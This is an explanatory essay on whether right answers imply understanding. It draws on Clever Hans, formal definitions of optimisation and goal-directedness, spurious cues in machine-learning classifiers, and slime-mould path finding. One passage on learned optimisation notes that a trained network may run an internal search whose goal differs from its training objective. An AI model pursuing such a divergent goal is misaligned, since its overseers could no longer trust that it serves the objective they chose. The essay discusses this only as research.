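# Does solving a problem require understanding it? Optimisation, search, deliberation and understanding

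## The inference from right answers to understanding

In the early 1900s, a horse in Berlin called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic. His owner, a former mathematics teacher named von Osten, had spent about four years teaching him with wooden pins, a counting frame and carrots, and by 1904 Hans was answering visitors' questions daily by tapping his right forefoot. Psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists still cite the case because it bears on whether something that solves a problem must also understand it. The same question comes up for other animals, for natural processes such as evolution and for computer programs. People often answer it without noticing, when they infer from "it gets the answers right" that "it knows what it is doing".

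Hans appeared to do much more than count. Asked for two fifths plus a half, he tapped nine and then ten. He also gave the factors of 28, named musical notes, told the time and spelled words by a number code. Experienced educators judged him to be at the level of a child of thirteen or fourteen. Many people suspected fraud, but his owner, von Osten, charged no fee, and Hans answered strangers when von Osten was away. In September 1904 a group of thirteen men, including a circus manager, looked for deliberate signals and found none.

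The psychologist Oskar Pfungst (1911), in *Clever Hans*, describes the tests that settled the matter that autumn. He gave the horse the same kind of problem both when the questioner knew the answer and when he did not. When the questioner did not know, Pfungst held up number cards so that only Hans could see them. For sums, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans heard both. Pfungst mixed the two conditions, so nobody could blame the failures on the horse being tired or sulky.

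| Task | Right answers when the questioner knew | Right answers when he did not |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a number card | 98% of 42 | 8% of 49 |
| Picking out a written word | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Adding two whispered numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |

Over all the series, Hans scored 90 to 100% in the first condition and at most 10% in the second. Large blinders had much the same effect. With the questioner in view, Hans got 89% of 56 problems right; with the questioner hidden, he got 6% of 35. (In another eleven tests Pfungst could not tell whether the horse had managed to peek.)

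The blinders showed only that Hans needed to see something. Pfungst learned what by watching von Osten. A questioner leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When the taps reached the expected number, the questioner's head jerked up slightly, and Hans stopped. Once Pfungst knew the signal, he could give it on purpose. He asked for 3 plus 4, kept still until the fourteenth tap, and Hans tapped 14. In the laboratory, he then played the horse's part, tapping with his hand while people thought hard of a number. Of 25 people, 23 made the same kind of movement, almost always without knowing it.

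### The four steps

Von Osten thought he had been reasonable. After such success, he told the investigators, he was "warranted in my belief in the horse's power of independent thought". Written out in full, his reasoning goes like this:

1. The system reliably gives right answers to a problem.
2. This is not luck, so something accounts for the fit between answers and problem.
3. What accounts for it is a representation of the problem inside the system.
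4. A system that reaches its answers by such a representation understands the problem.

"System" means anything that produces answers, whether an animal, a person, a program or a physical process. A representation is an inner state that stands for something else, guides behaviour because it does, and can be wrong about it.

In von Osten's courtyard, steps 1 and 2 were both true of Hans. If a horse tapping at random got one sum in ten right, which is about what Hans managed when the questioner didn't know the answer, its chance of getting 29 or more out of 31 would be less than one in 10<sup>26</sup>. The reasoning fails at step 3. Hans may well have had some inner state that tracked the questioner's head, but he didn't need one that stood for three, four or their sum.

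Von Osten had a better argument than Hans's right answers alone. There were too many possible sums to drill the horse on them all, so when he began to solve new ones, von Osten concluded that Hans understood what numbers mean. Most people still look for success on new cases when they want to rule out rote learning. The test failed here because Hans was responding to cues from a questioner who could do the new sums too.

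Pfungst made a mistake in the other direction. Before the tests, he held that right answers without a knowing questioner "could be the result of a rational process only". But two writers of the time, Zell and Freund, had already proposed that Hans had an enormous memory, and a horse that had memorised the sums would have passed the whispering test without understanding addition. The experiment was a good way to find out whether Hans was getting the answers from the questioner, but if he had passed, several explanations other than understanding would have remained possible.

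### One route, found four ways

An example helps to distinguish the words in steps 3 and 4 that people use loosely in everyday speech. Several sunken lanes run from a farm down to a village, forking and rejoining on the way, and the problem is to find the shortest route down.

Water let in at the top of a hill can reveal the shortest route through the lanes to a village below. It trickles into every lane, and if it flows equally fast in all of them, the first water to reach the village has taken the shortest route. The same holds if the water enters through another gate on the hill. This is optimisation, a process that leads from a wide set of starting points to a much smaller set of outcomes that rank high by some standard, called the objective. Here the objective is shortness, and only an onlooker applies it, since nothing in the water measures length.

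A farmhand without a map might try a different way down each day and keep to the one that took the fewest steps. This method is search, producing several candidate answers and keeping those that score better. He ends up in the right lane but may not know how the others connect.

A walker with a mental map of the lanes has a representation of them. She uses it to find her way, and it can mislead her, for instance if it shows a gate that the farmer has since bricked up. If she adds up the lengths of the possible routes before setting out and takes the shortest, she is deliberating, which means working out what the options would lead to and comparing the results before acting.

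The last walker has the map and also knows why the mill lane is shortest. It has the only bridge, while the other routes go round by the ford. She can therefore explain her choice and say what to do if the bridge falls. Roughly, understanding a problem means grasping how its parts depend on one another well enough to explain the answer and adapt it when the problem changes, though philosophers dispute the exact account. Much of the argument about step 4 depends on how much advantage this walker really has over someone who would just erase the bridge from the map and add up the lengths again.

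All four methods choose the same lane. In Plato's *Meno* (1924 translation), Socrates makes this point with the road to Larisa, a town in Thessaly. A man who has never been there but has a right opinion about the way guides travellers just as well as a man who knows it. Meno objects that the man who knows will always be right and the other only sometimes. Socrates replies that a man with a right opinion is right for as long as he holds it. Plato concludes that knowledge differs from right opinion because opinions don't last unless "causal reasoning" ties them down.

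The water example is a problem for this test of understanding. If someone blocks the mill lane, the water immediately takes the next shortest way, more dependably than a walker with an old map. Its success lasts without any reasoning behind it. But the water can't identify the best alternative to the mill lane until someone blocks the lane.

### Other places the fit can come from

When a system's right answers are not due to chance, an internal representation of the problem is one possible explanation. Others are the process that built the system, the environment it works in, and the person who poses the questions and reads the answers.

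A printed tide table gives the right time of high water for every day of the year because its builder worked out the times, and nobody thinks the paper understands astronomy. The builder need not be a person, since natural selection made the lens of the eye. Hans's skill was built by years of bread and carrots as rewards, which made him very good at noticing head movements. Pfungst calls this "an unintentional by-product" of a failed attempt at education. But pointing to the builder does not by itself refute step 3, and one also has to say what the process put into the system. Evolution and schooling built human arithmetic too, and what they built may include a representation of numbers.

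Much of the water's success comes from its environment, because the lanes fix which way is shortest, and something similar may be true of a slime mould that finds the shortest way through a maze. For a program that learns from examples, the environment includes the examples. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes an image classifier, examined by Lapuschkin and colleagues in 2019, that recognised horses almost perfectly. Many of the horse pictures carried a copyright tag, and the program was using the tag, which its accuracy score did not reveal. The program presumably had an inner state that represented something, but it was the wrong thing, so step 3 has to specify a representation *of the problem*.

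Researchers now call this the Clever Hans effect. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026), a study of medical speech recordings, defines it as strong performance that exploits features irrelevant to the task but correlated with the right answers. The paper cites a test of programs that diagnose COVID-19 from chest X-rays, in which some models performed just as well when the lungs were covered. This suggests that those models relied on something other than signs of disease, though it does not show what. Pfungst had removed the cue he suspected Hans was using and found that the horse stopped answering correctly, whereas the X-ray test removed the evidence that a diagnosis should depend on.

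Hans's questioners supplied his answers, and onlookers interpreted them in ways that made him seem to understand even more. When he got an easy sum wrong, his admirers called him stubborn. When he failed a questioner who did not know the answer, they said he had sensed the ignorance and lost respect. Excuses like these protect step 1 from any counterexample. People also took the manner of his tapping as evidence of thought. He tapped faster when the number was large, as if he knew he had many taps to make, but Pfungst found that von Osten leaned farther forward for large numbers and that the lean set the pace. An extra tap looked like a miscount, but it happened because the questioner's head jerked a moment late.

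### Reliable over what range

"Reliably" in step 1 means little unless we specify which cases it covers. Hans was reliable when a practised questioner who knew the answer stood in view, up to about three and a half metres away. Beyond four and a half metres he got nothing right, and his answers also got worse towards evening. "Hans adds correctly" and "Hans stops when the questioner looks up" fit the ordinary courtyard performances equally well. Their predictions differ only in cases that von Osten's visitors had no reason to try.

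The success rate of current language models, the programs behind chatbots, depends on the range of cases they must get right. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models were right 96 to 98% of the time on a single try. They tried each variant four times, making sixteen tries per family, and each model got at least one try right in every family. When a family counted only if all sixteen tries were right, their average fell to 85.8%.

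So the same models score 100%, about 97% or about 86%, depending on how "reliably" is defined. If errors were random, a model that is right 97% of the time would get sixteen answers in a row right with probability 0.97<sup>16</sup>, or about 61%. The real figure is much higher, which means that the mistakes are concentrated in a few families and the models are very dependable on the rest. Vision accounts for 73% of the wrong answers across all 18 models.

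The shaky families don't prove that understanding is missing. Kelly and colleagues chose questions that some model had already failed, which lowers the models' scores. They also gave one question from each family to four people working alone, and kept only those that at least three had solved. The people were right 90.8% of the time. The researchers attributed every miss to human error, and nobody would take those misses as proof that the people didn't understand counting.

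René Descartes thought that a wide enough range of tasks would settle the question. In a passage from 1637, reprinted in *Descartes's Method for Certainty of Knowledge*, he grants that a machine might do many things as well as people or better. He argues that its failures at other tasks would expose it, because reason is "an universal instrument" while a machine needs a particular arrangement of parts for each action, so no real machine could hold enough arrangements to cover everything. This is an argument for step 3, and it gets stronger as the range of tasks grows, because it becomes harder to believe that the machine has a separate trick for each one.

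Inferring understanding from right answers across many tasks assumes that different tasks need different tricks. The horse Hans answered questions on fractions, calendars, spelling and harmony, but he relied on one small movement of the questioner's head for nearly all the answers he tapped. Von Osten would have learned nothing new by testing him on ten more school subjects. Showing Hans a card that nobody else could see was enough to reveal that he depended on the cue.

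## What makes a process an optimisation

Water finding the mill lane, Hans stopping at the right tap and a walker following her map all look like optimisation from the outside. Optimisation covers steps 1 and 2 of von Osten's reasoning. Whether it also covers part of step 3, the representation inside the system, depends on the definition. Some writers define optimisation by what a system does and others by what happens inside it, and they disagree about things as simple as a bottle cap.

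### How small a target

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed a way to put a number on optimisation. Rank all the possible outcomes, count those that rank at least as high as the one the process reached, and divide by the total. If that share is *p*, the optimisation power in bits is

log<sub>2</sub>(1/*p*)

A process that reaches the best of 1,024 outcomes has *p* = 1/1,024. Its power is 10 bits, since 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024. If it reaches only the fourth best, *p* is 4/1,024 and the power is 8 bits. Each extra bit halves the number of outcomes that are at least as good as the one reached.

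Optimisation can still be measured in bits when some outcomes are tied. *Draft: Introduction to optimization* (2023) gives the example of tossing three coins, where results with more heads rank higher. One of the eight possible results has three heads, so getting three heads counts as 3 bits. Four of the eight have at least two heads, so getting exactly two counts as 1 bit. Getting one head counts as about 0.19 bits, and getting none counts as 0 bits.

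If the lanes to the village allow 32 different routes, anything that ends up on the shortest scores 5 bits, whether it is the water, the farmhand who tried a new way each day or the walker who added up the lengths on her map. Hans also scores highly by this measure. If we rank the possible results of his 31 whispered sums by the number right, and compare him with a horse that gets one sum in ten by luck, his 29 right answers come to about 88 bits. The calculation is correct, but the 88 bits belong to the horse and the questioner together.

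Some readers complained that Yudkowsky's measure leaves out effort. Climbing the only hill and finding the highest of a thousand peaks get the same score if the targets are equally small. Yudkowsky replied that he was measuring only how small the target is, because one kind of search may get stuck on a problem that another solves at once.

The observer has to supply both the ranking of outcomes and their weights, meaning how likely each outcome would have been without any optimisation. The *Draft* describes space probes that land on a foggy planet and surprise the people who sent them by rolling together into clusters, because the planet has craters. If one crater is divided into 1,024 equal patches, a probe at rest in the lowest patch has 10 bits of optimisation power for an observer who thought all the patches equally likely. An observer who knew about the crater would have been almost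 certain the probe would end up there, so for them the power is close to zero. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) uses what would happen by default, for instance if nobody acted, as its baseline. The crater has no optimisation power by that measure, because probes roll downhill by default.

The ranking is a bigger problem, because every outcome comes top of some ranking. Yudkowsky gives the example of thirty coin tosses that produce a random-looking string. If a mind wanted that string, it hit a target of one in 2<sup>30</sup>, which is 30 bits. He responds by counting the bits needed to state the ranking. Saying that a mind wanted this string takes 30 bits, as many as writing down the tosses, so including the wish doesn't shorten the description. We don't need a wish to explain a coin that always lands heads either, because "it always lands heads" is already a shorter description.

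Yudkowsky thinks we should call a process optimisation when we can predict its outcome but not its steps. A beginner, for example, can predict that a chess master will beat him without predicting any of the moves. Yudkowsky admits that this test depends on what the observer can predict, and that a powerful enough mind could describe human brains as moving parts without mentioning their aims. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues more generally that we can describe any system with outputs as if it had a goal, so we need a further principle to pick out the meaningful goals.

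Even with the ranking and weights fixed, a high score doesn't prove that an optimiser was involved. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay imagined knowing in advance that any optimiser present would reach at least 100 bits. A 10-bit outcome would then be evidence against an optimiser, even though chance produces an outcome that good only once in 1,024 tries.

### A tendency that survives disturbance

Yudkowsky's number depends only on where a process ends, whereas *The ground of optimization* (Alex Flint, 2020) defines optimisation by how the process gets there. Flint calls a system optimising if it tends to move towards a small set of target configurations (complete states of the system) from anywhere in a larger set, called the basin of attraction, and keeps doing so when disturbed. The definition doesn't separate the thing that optimises from the thing it works on. For example, builders, bricks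 and building site are one system, which tends towards a finished house even if someone knocks down a wall overnight.

His first example is a program that computes the square root of two. It looks for the *x* that makes (*x*² − 2)² as small as possible, by a method called gradient descent: take a guess, work out the slope of the curve at that point, and move the guess a little way downhill. The slope is 4*x*(*x*² − 2), so with step size *s* each step replaces *x* by

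*x* − *s* · 4*x*(*x*² − 2)

Flint starts from 1 with a step size of 0.001, which takes more than a thousand steps. With a step size of 0.05, it takes only a handful. At *x* = 1 the slope is −4, so the next guess is 1 + 0.05 · 4 = 1.2. At 1.2 the slope is −2.688, so the guess after that is 1.3344. In the right-hand column below, someone overwrites the guess with 1.8 after the third step.

| Step | Left alone | Disturbed after step 3 |
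|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
| 1 | 1.2000 | 1.2000 |
| 2 | 1.3344 | 1.3344 |
| 3 | 1.3929 | 1.3929, overwritten with 1.8000 |
| 4 | 1.4096 | 1.3536 |
| 5 | 1.4133 | 1.3990 |
| 6 | 1.4140 | 1.4110 |
| 7 | 1.4142 | 1.4136 |
| 8 | 1.4142 | 1.4141 |
| 9 | 1.4142 | 1.4142 |

The disturbance adds two steps but does not change the answer. Flint points out that most programs would crash or give a wrong result if someone changed a variable they were using.

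Flint describes the basin here as every number the computer can store, which is too broad. If someone overwrites the guess with 3, the next step overshoots to −1.2 and the program settles on −1.4142, the other number whose square is 2. If they overwrite it with 4, the guesses swing wider and wider. Flint's smaller steps push these limits further out but don't remove them. A guess of exactly zero never moves, because the slope there is zero. These limits are consistent with his definition, since Flint himself holds that every basin has an edge.

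A ball in a valley also passes. It still rolls to the bottom after a push, though not if someone reshapes it into a cube. Flint then adds a robot with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom. The robot can lift the ball over a barrier that would have stopped it, so the new system withstands more kinds of disturbance, and Flint counts it as a stronger optimising system. The new system is also easier to redirect, because a tiny change to the robot's memory could make it push the ball to the top of the valley, while no tiny change to the ball alone would send it there.

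A tree also meets the definition, because it grows from a seed towards its full size and grows again if someone cuts off a branch or even the trunk. Flint argues that the tree can't be divided into a part that optimises and a part that is optimised. Even DNA isn't a separate optimiser, because every cell has its own copy and DNA does nothing without the cell's machinery. Billiard balls in motion don't meet the definition, because moving one changes where they all come to rest.

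A reader put a harder case to Flint: a metal bar that is hot at one end. Its temperature evens out from almost any starting pattern, and does so again after someone briefly holds a flame to it. So the bar seems to qualify, and it survives damage that would disable a computer. In his essay, Flint had discussed a similar case, the universe running down to a uniform gas. He called it at best an extremely weak optimising system, because nearly all possible arrangements of matter are already close to that state, so the target is hardly smaller than the basin. By the same reasoning, the bar is at best a very weak optimiser if we count the ways its atoms can move, since nearly all of them produce an even temperature. If we count temperature patterns instead, the even one is a single pattern among a vast number, and the bar looks like a powerful optimiser.

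### Objections to Flint

Whether a process clears the bar depends heavily on the choice of configurations, and critics found ways to exploit this. Attaching ten switches to any machine and having it set them all to zero at every tick makes the basin 1,024 times larger without enlarging the target. The choice of target matters just as much. Flint says a satellite is not an optimising system, since a nudge leaves it in a new orbit permanently. But if the target is wreckage on the ground, a satellite in low orbit qualifies, because drag will bring it down from any such orbit. Flint requires counting the physical states of the whole system, so the computer's atoms rather than the variable *x*. That excludes variables that exist only on paper, but it doesn't exclude real switches or provide a rule for choosing the target.

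Another objection concerns programs that solve a problem in one go. To minimise *x*² − 6*x* + 10, a program can set the slope, 2*x* − 6, equal to zero and get *x* = 3. Most people would call this optimisation, but the program doesn't move a guess towards a target. Flint replied that in practice most numerical methods repeat a step somewhere. Even the formula for quadratic equations contains a square root, which computers usually find by repeated correction. He conceded that one-shot methods exist and that his definition departs from ordinary usage, but they lack the property that interests him, which is that the process corrects errors. If someone changes the 6 to an 8 halfway through, the program answers 4 and nothing corrects it.

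A third critic said that Flint had only renamed the attractor, a term from the mathematics of systems that change over time. An attractor is a set of states that a system tends towards from many starting points, which together form its basin. The system therefore returns after any disturbance that leaves it in the basin. Flint's essay had said that the two ideas are very close. The critic concluded that the definition's value had to lie mainly in its applications, and thought that these left out learning. An agent can steer towards its goal in many different environments without knowing beforehand which one it is in, whereas a vacuum bubble or a warming climate just follows its course.

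Biologists and philosophers have the same argument about goals. According to *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (2026), Heylighen proposed in 2023 that a system is goal-directed to the extent that disturbances do not push it out of its basin. Some classic signs of purpose, such as reaching the same end from different starts and persisting against obstacles, then follow from the mathematics. The paper applies this to moving patterns in a computer simulation called Lenia, whose attractor is their own shape, and leaves open whether the form of the basin is enough for a general measure. *A Matter of Time* (2026) holds that agency requires more, because a system can return to its attractor after a disturbance without anticipating anything. The program in the table above is an example. Each new guess depends only on the slope at the current one, and the program recovers from the disturbance without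 preparing for it or registering that it happened.

### Looking inside

In 2018 the AI researcher Daniel Filan gave two counterexamples to definitions of optimisation based on effects. Suppose a system optimises something to the extent that there is much more of it than there would be if the system were missing or behaved at random. By this definition, a bottle cap optimises for water in the bottle, because without the cap the water would spill or evaporate. Filan's liver also optimises his bank balance, because without it he would be dead and earning nothing, and it is hard to think of anything else the liver could do that would make him much richer.

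Yudkowsky's test excludes the cap because "a rigid object of a certain shape" is a simpler description than one that mentions aims. The test works less well for the liver, which is too complicated for a short mechanical description. Flint excludes the cap because its basin is no larger than its target, so a water molecule that gets out has no tendency to go back in. In the liver example, he holds that the man and the surrounding economy form an optimising system, and that asking whether the liver does the optimising is like asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting. This is consistent, but it doesn't help much with step 3, which is a claim about what is inside one particular thing.

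Filan wanted a definition that one could check by reading a system's code, without running it. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Evan Hubinger and colleagues, 2019) gives such a definition, in which a system is an optimiser if it searches internally through a space of candidates, such as plans or outputs, for those that score high by an objective "explicitly represented within the system". Hubinger called this a very mechanistic definition in an interview with Filan on the podcast AXRP (2021). By this definition the bottle cap is not an optimiser, but the person who designed it by searching through possible tools is. In the paper's terms, the cap and the liver have a purpose, which is what they have been optimised to do, but no goal, which is what something itself optimises for.

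The distinction between having a purpose and running a search matters in machine learning. A training program adjusts a network until it scores well on an objective that people chose. Every network trained this way has a purpose, but it may or may not have learned to run a search of its own. If it has, the goal of that search may differ from the training objective.

The definition is harder to apply than it looks. Flint's program computes (*x*² − 2)² at every step but never uses the result, because it updates the guess using only the slope. If that computation were deleted, the program would produce exactly the same numbers, but its objective would no longer be written anywhere. One could argue that the slope formula still represents the objective, but then "explicitly" means much less. The one-shot program presents the opposite difficulty. It can have its objective written out in full and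 find the best possible answer, yet it never considers a second candidate.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) finds problems with how both mechanism-based and behaviour-based accounts decide what counts as goal-directed. It concludes that no measure of goal-directedness is objective, and that such measures show only how well a formal model fits a system. This seems too strong for some programs. A chess program whose code lists the legal moves in a position, scores each and picks the highest is searching on any reasonable reading. The conclusion is more persuasive for a trained network, where nobody wrote such steps and a researcher has to decide which patterns of activity count as candidates and scores.

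### Selection and control

Abram Demski (2019), in *Selection vs Control*, objected that Hubinger's definition covers only half of what people mean by optimisation. (Filan credited him with the bottle cap example.) A selection process can try many candidates and keep one. Demski's model case is simulated annealing, a search method that repeatedly alters a candidate at random, accepting improvements and, early on, some changes for the worse, with only the final output mattering. A control process has only one run and must steer it by feedback. A heat-seeking missile, for example, cannot fly ten trial paths and keep the best.

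The difference affects how easily we can apply Yudkowsky's measure. A simulated annealing program specifies the candidates and the scoring rule, so we can compare its output with a candidate picked at random. The missile takes only one path, so to say how small a target it hit, an observer has to decide which other flights were possible and what an unguided missile would have done. The observer may also have to guess the scoring rule, because a controller doesn't need to contain one.

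Demski arranges his examples as a ladder, from things that nobody would call an agent to things that some people would.

| System | How it gets its result | Target represented inside | Search inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle cap | Stays put, with no sensors and no moving parts to steer | No | No |
| Thermostat | Senses the temperature and corrects it | Usually, as a set temperature | No |
| Plant | Many linked corrections, like a very complex thermostat | Not apparently | No |
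| Guided missile | Tracks its target with a simple world model | Yes | Probably not |
| Chess program | Considers many moves and scores each | Yes | Yes |

By Hubinger's definition, only the chess program is an optimiser. A plant doesn't count, although it achieves complicated things in a complicated environment. The missile has a world model, a representation it can use to predict where its target will be, but it doesn't count either if it steers by fixed formulas. Demski supposes that it steers this way, though he says he isn't sure how real missiles work. He thinks things start to look like agents somewhere below the top rung.

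The chess program fits both sides of Demski's distinction. It is a controller in the game because it can't take moves back, but it chooses each move by selection among imagined ones. Demski regards this as the best known way to build a powerful controller. The search can do only as well as the program's model of the game, but whether a move is good depends on the real game. A selection process can also produce a controller, as natural selection does when it produces a plant. A good search algorithm is itself partly a controller, because it can't get back the time it uses to test each candidate.

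Demski could not find a criterion that separates selection from control in every case. He considered whether selection is optimisation with perfect feedback on every candidate, but common methods of training networks get only rough feedback, and a thermostat with a perfect thermometer is still a controller. He also considered whether selection means that one choice doesn't affect the value of later ones. By that criterion, a gambler playing a row of slot machines with fixed odds would be doing selection, but Demski counts this as control because every pull costs the gambler money. The best proposal he found is that only the final result matters in selection, while every result along the way matters in control. Natural selection is a counterexample, since each generation has to survive. He ends by suggesting that the terms may distinguish ways of analysing a system rather than kinds of system,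 and says he is probably still somewhat confused.

### What optimisation tells us about step 3

If optimisation is a matter of behaviour, a system can qualify regardless of what is inside it. The ball that rolls to the bottom of the valley has no internal representation of the valley, while the robot that carries a ball there may well have a map of it. The robot can also cope with a barrier that would stop the ball, so the range of disturbances a system survives may hint at what is inside it. But neither Yudkowsky's measure nor Flint's definition requires a representation. Even if von Osten had shown that Hans optimised, to 88 bits and against many disturbances, step 3 would have been as doubtful as before.

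Hubinger's definition requires a system to contain candidates and a standard for scoring them. Checking whether a system meets it means looking at the mechanism, because the one-shot program and the one that moves downhill in small steps can give the same answer. The mechanism may be very simple. A program that draws random numbers between 1 and 2, squares each, and keeps the one whose square is closest to 2 will arrive at 1.414 if it runs long enough. It searches, and its objective is written in its code, so it fully meets the definition. But it has no basis for explaining why the answer lies between 1.4 and 1.5, and it can't use its result to get the square root of 8, which is exactly twice as large. Unlike this program, Demski's missile has an inner state that represents an aircraft's position, and a decoy flare can make that state wrong. But if the missile steers by formula, it doesn't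 search, because it never compares one course with another.

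## Physical processes that find shortest paths

The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* has no nervous system, but it can often find the shortest way through a maze. Unlike steering a missile, this seems to require comparing routes, because "shortest" is a comparison. The mould is a single yellow cell with many nuclei. It lives on rotting wood and can grow more than a foot across. Fluid streams back and forth through a network of tubes in its body, carrying nutrients and chemical signals.

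### The maze and the railway

The best-known experiment is by Nakagaki, Yamada and Tóth (2000), in *Intelligence: Maze-solving by an amoeboid organism*. They cut a maze about four centimetres square from plastic film and laid it on moist agar jelly. The mould avoids the film because it is dry. They put pieces of mould in the corridors, which grew together and filled the maze. Then they placed a block of agar with ground oats at each of two exits. Within four hours the mould had shrunk back from the dead ends, and four hours later a single thick tube joined the two blocks. The mould found this route by withdrawing from the rest of the maze, rather than by exploring from an entrance as a mouse would.

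The route divided in two places. In one, the branches were about 33 and 41 mm long, and the mould always kept the shorter. In the other, they were about 44 and 45 mm, and tubes formed about equally often along each. The researchers attributed this to the tubes' meandering, which can easily outweigh a 2% difference in length. Whyte, in *Maze-solving by an Amoeboid Organism*, a science-fair guide to the experiment, counts 14 trials out of 19 in which the mould took the shortest route or the one 2% longer, so by that standard it failed about a quarter of the time.

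Later accounts have overstated these results. Bonifaci, Mehlhorn and Varma (2011), in *Physarum Can Compute Shortest Paths*, write that the mould retracted to the shortest path in all the experiments. But Akita, Schenz and colleagues (2017), in *Current reinforcement model reproduces center-in-center vein trajectory of Physarum polycephalum*, repeated the maze experiment and often saw the mould settle on a longer route. Only one of the four networks they show took the shortest route. The result varied with the amounts of mould and food as well as the meandering.

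In *Rules for biologically-inspired adaptive network design*, Tero, Takagi and colleagues (2010) placed 36 pieces of food in the positions of cities around Tokyo and a small mould on Tokyo itself. The mould spread over most of the land, then thinned out into a network of larger tubes. In some runs they shone light on the areas representing mountains, lakes and sea, because the mould avoids bright light. They compared the resulting networks with the real railway, which has to meet several demands at once. They measured both against the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of direct links that joins all the cities.

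| Measure | Railway | Slime mould |
|---|---|---|
| Cost: total length (tree = 1) | about 1.8 | 1.75 ± 0.30 |
| Efficiency: average distance between two cities (tree = 1) | 0.85 | 0.85 ± 0.04 |
| Fault tolerance: share of single breaks that cut off part of the network | 4% | 20 ± 13%, or 14 ± 4% with the lighting |

No single network is best, because the tree is the shortest but any break cuts it in two, and each extra link that protects against this adds length. The mould's networks were similar to the railway in total length and efficiency, but clearly less fault tolerant. A computer model of the mould, with well-chosen settings, found a better trade-off than either, with about 0.7 units of fault tolerance per unit of length, compared with about 0.5 for the railway and the real moulds.

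### How the flow settles it

That model was a version of an earlier one by Tero, Kobayashi and Nakagaki (2007), in *A mathematical model for adaptive transport network in path finding*. It treats the mould as a network of pipes, with a fixed amount of fluid entering at one food source and leaving at the other. The flow through a tube, called its flux, is

*Q* = *D*(*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>2</sub>)/*L*

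where *L* is the tube's length, *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> are the pressures at its ends, and *D* is its conductivity, which measures how easily fluid passes. Conductivity rises with the fourth power of the radius, so a slightly wider tube carries much more. It also changes over time:

d*D*/d*t* = *f*(|*Q*|) − *D*

The function *f* increases with the flux, so flow widens a tube, while the −*D* term makes a tube shrink if nothing flows through it. Fluid can't flow through a tube that leads nowhere, so the conductivity of dead ends decays to zero.

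*Intelligent behaviors of amoeboid movement based on complex dynamics of soft matter* (Nakagaki and Guy, 2007) describes direct evidence that flow shapes the tubes. Experimenters warmed and cooled the two halves of a mould in opposite rhythm, which made fluid stream between them. Tubes along the stream survived or thickened, while those across it thinned or vanished. In a sheet of mould without tubes, tubes appeared after 15 to 20 minutes, but not when both halves were warmed and cooled together.

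Suppose two tubes, of lengths 1 and 2, join the same two food sources. Each starts with conductivity 0.5, and *f*(*Q*) = *Q*. Pushing one unit of fluid through the pair takes a pressure difference of 1/(0.5/1 + 0.5/2), or 1.333. The short tube then carries 0.667 and the long one 0.333. The short tube widens because its flux is larger than its conductivity, and the long tube narrows because its flux is smaller. In the table, each step moves the conductivities halfway towards the fluxes.

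| Step | *D*, short tube | *D*, long tube | Pressure difference | *Q*, short tube | *Q*, long tube |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1.333 | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 0.583 | 0.417 | 1.263 | 0.737 | 0.263 |
| 2 | 0.660 | 0.340 | 1.205 | 0.795 | 0.205 |
| 3 | 0.728 | 0.272 | 1.158 | 0.842 | 0.158 |
| 10 | 0.956 | 0.044 | 1.022 | 0.978 | 0.022 |

One line of algebra shows that the short tube has to win. Dividing each tube's equation by its conductivity gives the growth rate of the conductivity's logarithm, which is (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>2</sub>)/*L* − 1. Subtracting one tube's rate from the other's removes the −1:

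d/d*t* ln(*D*<sub>1</sub>/*D*<sub>2</sub>) = (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>2</sub>)(1/*L*<sub>1</sub> − 1/*L*<sub>2</sub>)

If tube 1 is shorter, the right-hand side is positive whatever the conductivities are. In the example, the pressure difference never falls below 1, so the ratio grows without limit. Giving the longer tube a higher starting conductivity only delays the outcome. If the longer tube starts at 0.9 and the shorter one at 0.1, the shorter tube overtakes the longer one on the sixth step.

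This argument doesn't carry over directly to real networks, where tubes branch and rejoin and the fluid in some of them can change direction. Bonifaci and colleagues proved that, with *f*(*Q*) = *Q*, every network that starts with all its tubes open converges to the shortest path, as long as only one path is shortest. Their proof relies on a quantity that keeps falling until the network reaches equilibrium. The main part of this quantity is the sum of each tube's length times its thickness, divided by the capacity of the network's tightest bottleneck. They say they found it by analysing parallel tubes, running many simulations "and guessing". No part of the mould has to compute this quantity, or even the length of a route.

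### When the longer tube wins

Everything so far depends on *f*(*Q*) = *Q*. Tero and colleagues also tried *f*(*Q*) = *Q*<sup>*μ*</sup> with other exponents, and the outcome changed.

With an exponent below 1, both tubes remain and the shorter one ends up thicker. For lengths 1 and 2 and an exponent of one half, the formula gives the shorter tube 80% of the flow permanently.

With an exponent above 1, only one tube survives, but it may be the longer one. The tube with the larger starting value of *D*<sup>*μ*−1</sup>/*L*<sup>*μ*</sup> survives, where *D* is conductivity, *L* is length and *μ* is the exponent. At an exponent of 2, a tube twice as long wins if it starts with more than four times the conductivity. As the exponent rises, the network settles on one tube faster, and the longer tube needs a smaller advantage in starting conductivity to win. Of these exponents, only 1 always leaves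 just the shorter tube, but the network then settles slowly.

The real mould's exponent probably isn't 1. Akita and colleagues call that value unrealistic because the network would take impractically long to choose between routes of similar length. By the logarithm formula, the difference between 1/*L*<sub>1</sub> and 1/*L*<sub>2</sub> is tiny for branches of 44 and 45 mm, so the choice proceeds more than twenty times as slowly as in the example (measuring length in units of the shorter branch each time). They think an exponent of about 1.33 fits the organism better. At that value, the 2007 formula predicts that the mould will keep a branch that is 2% longer if its conductivity starts about 8% higher, which requires only a 2% larger radius. The 41 mm branch would need to start with about 2.4 times the conductivity of the 33 mm one. This agrees well with the original maze, where the mould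 always chose the 33 mm branch over the 41 mm one but split roughly evenly between the 44 and 45 mm branches.

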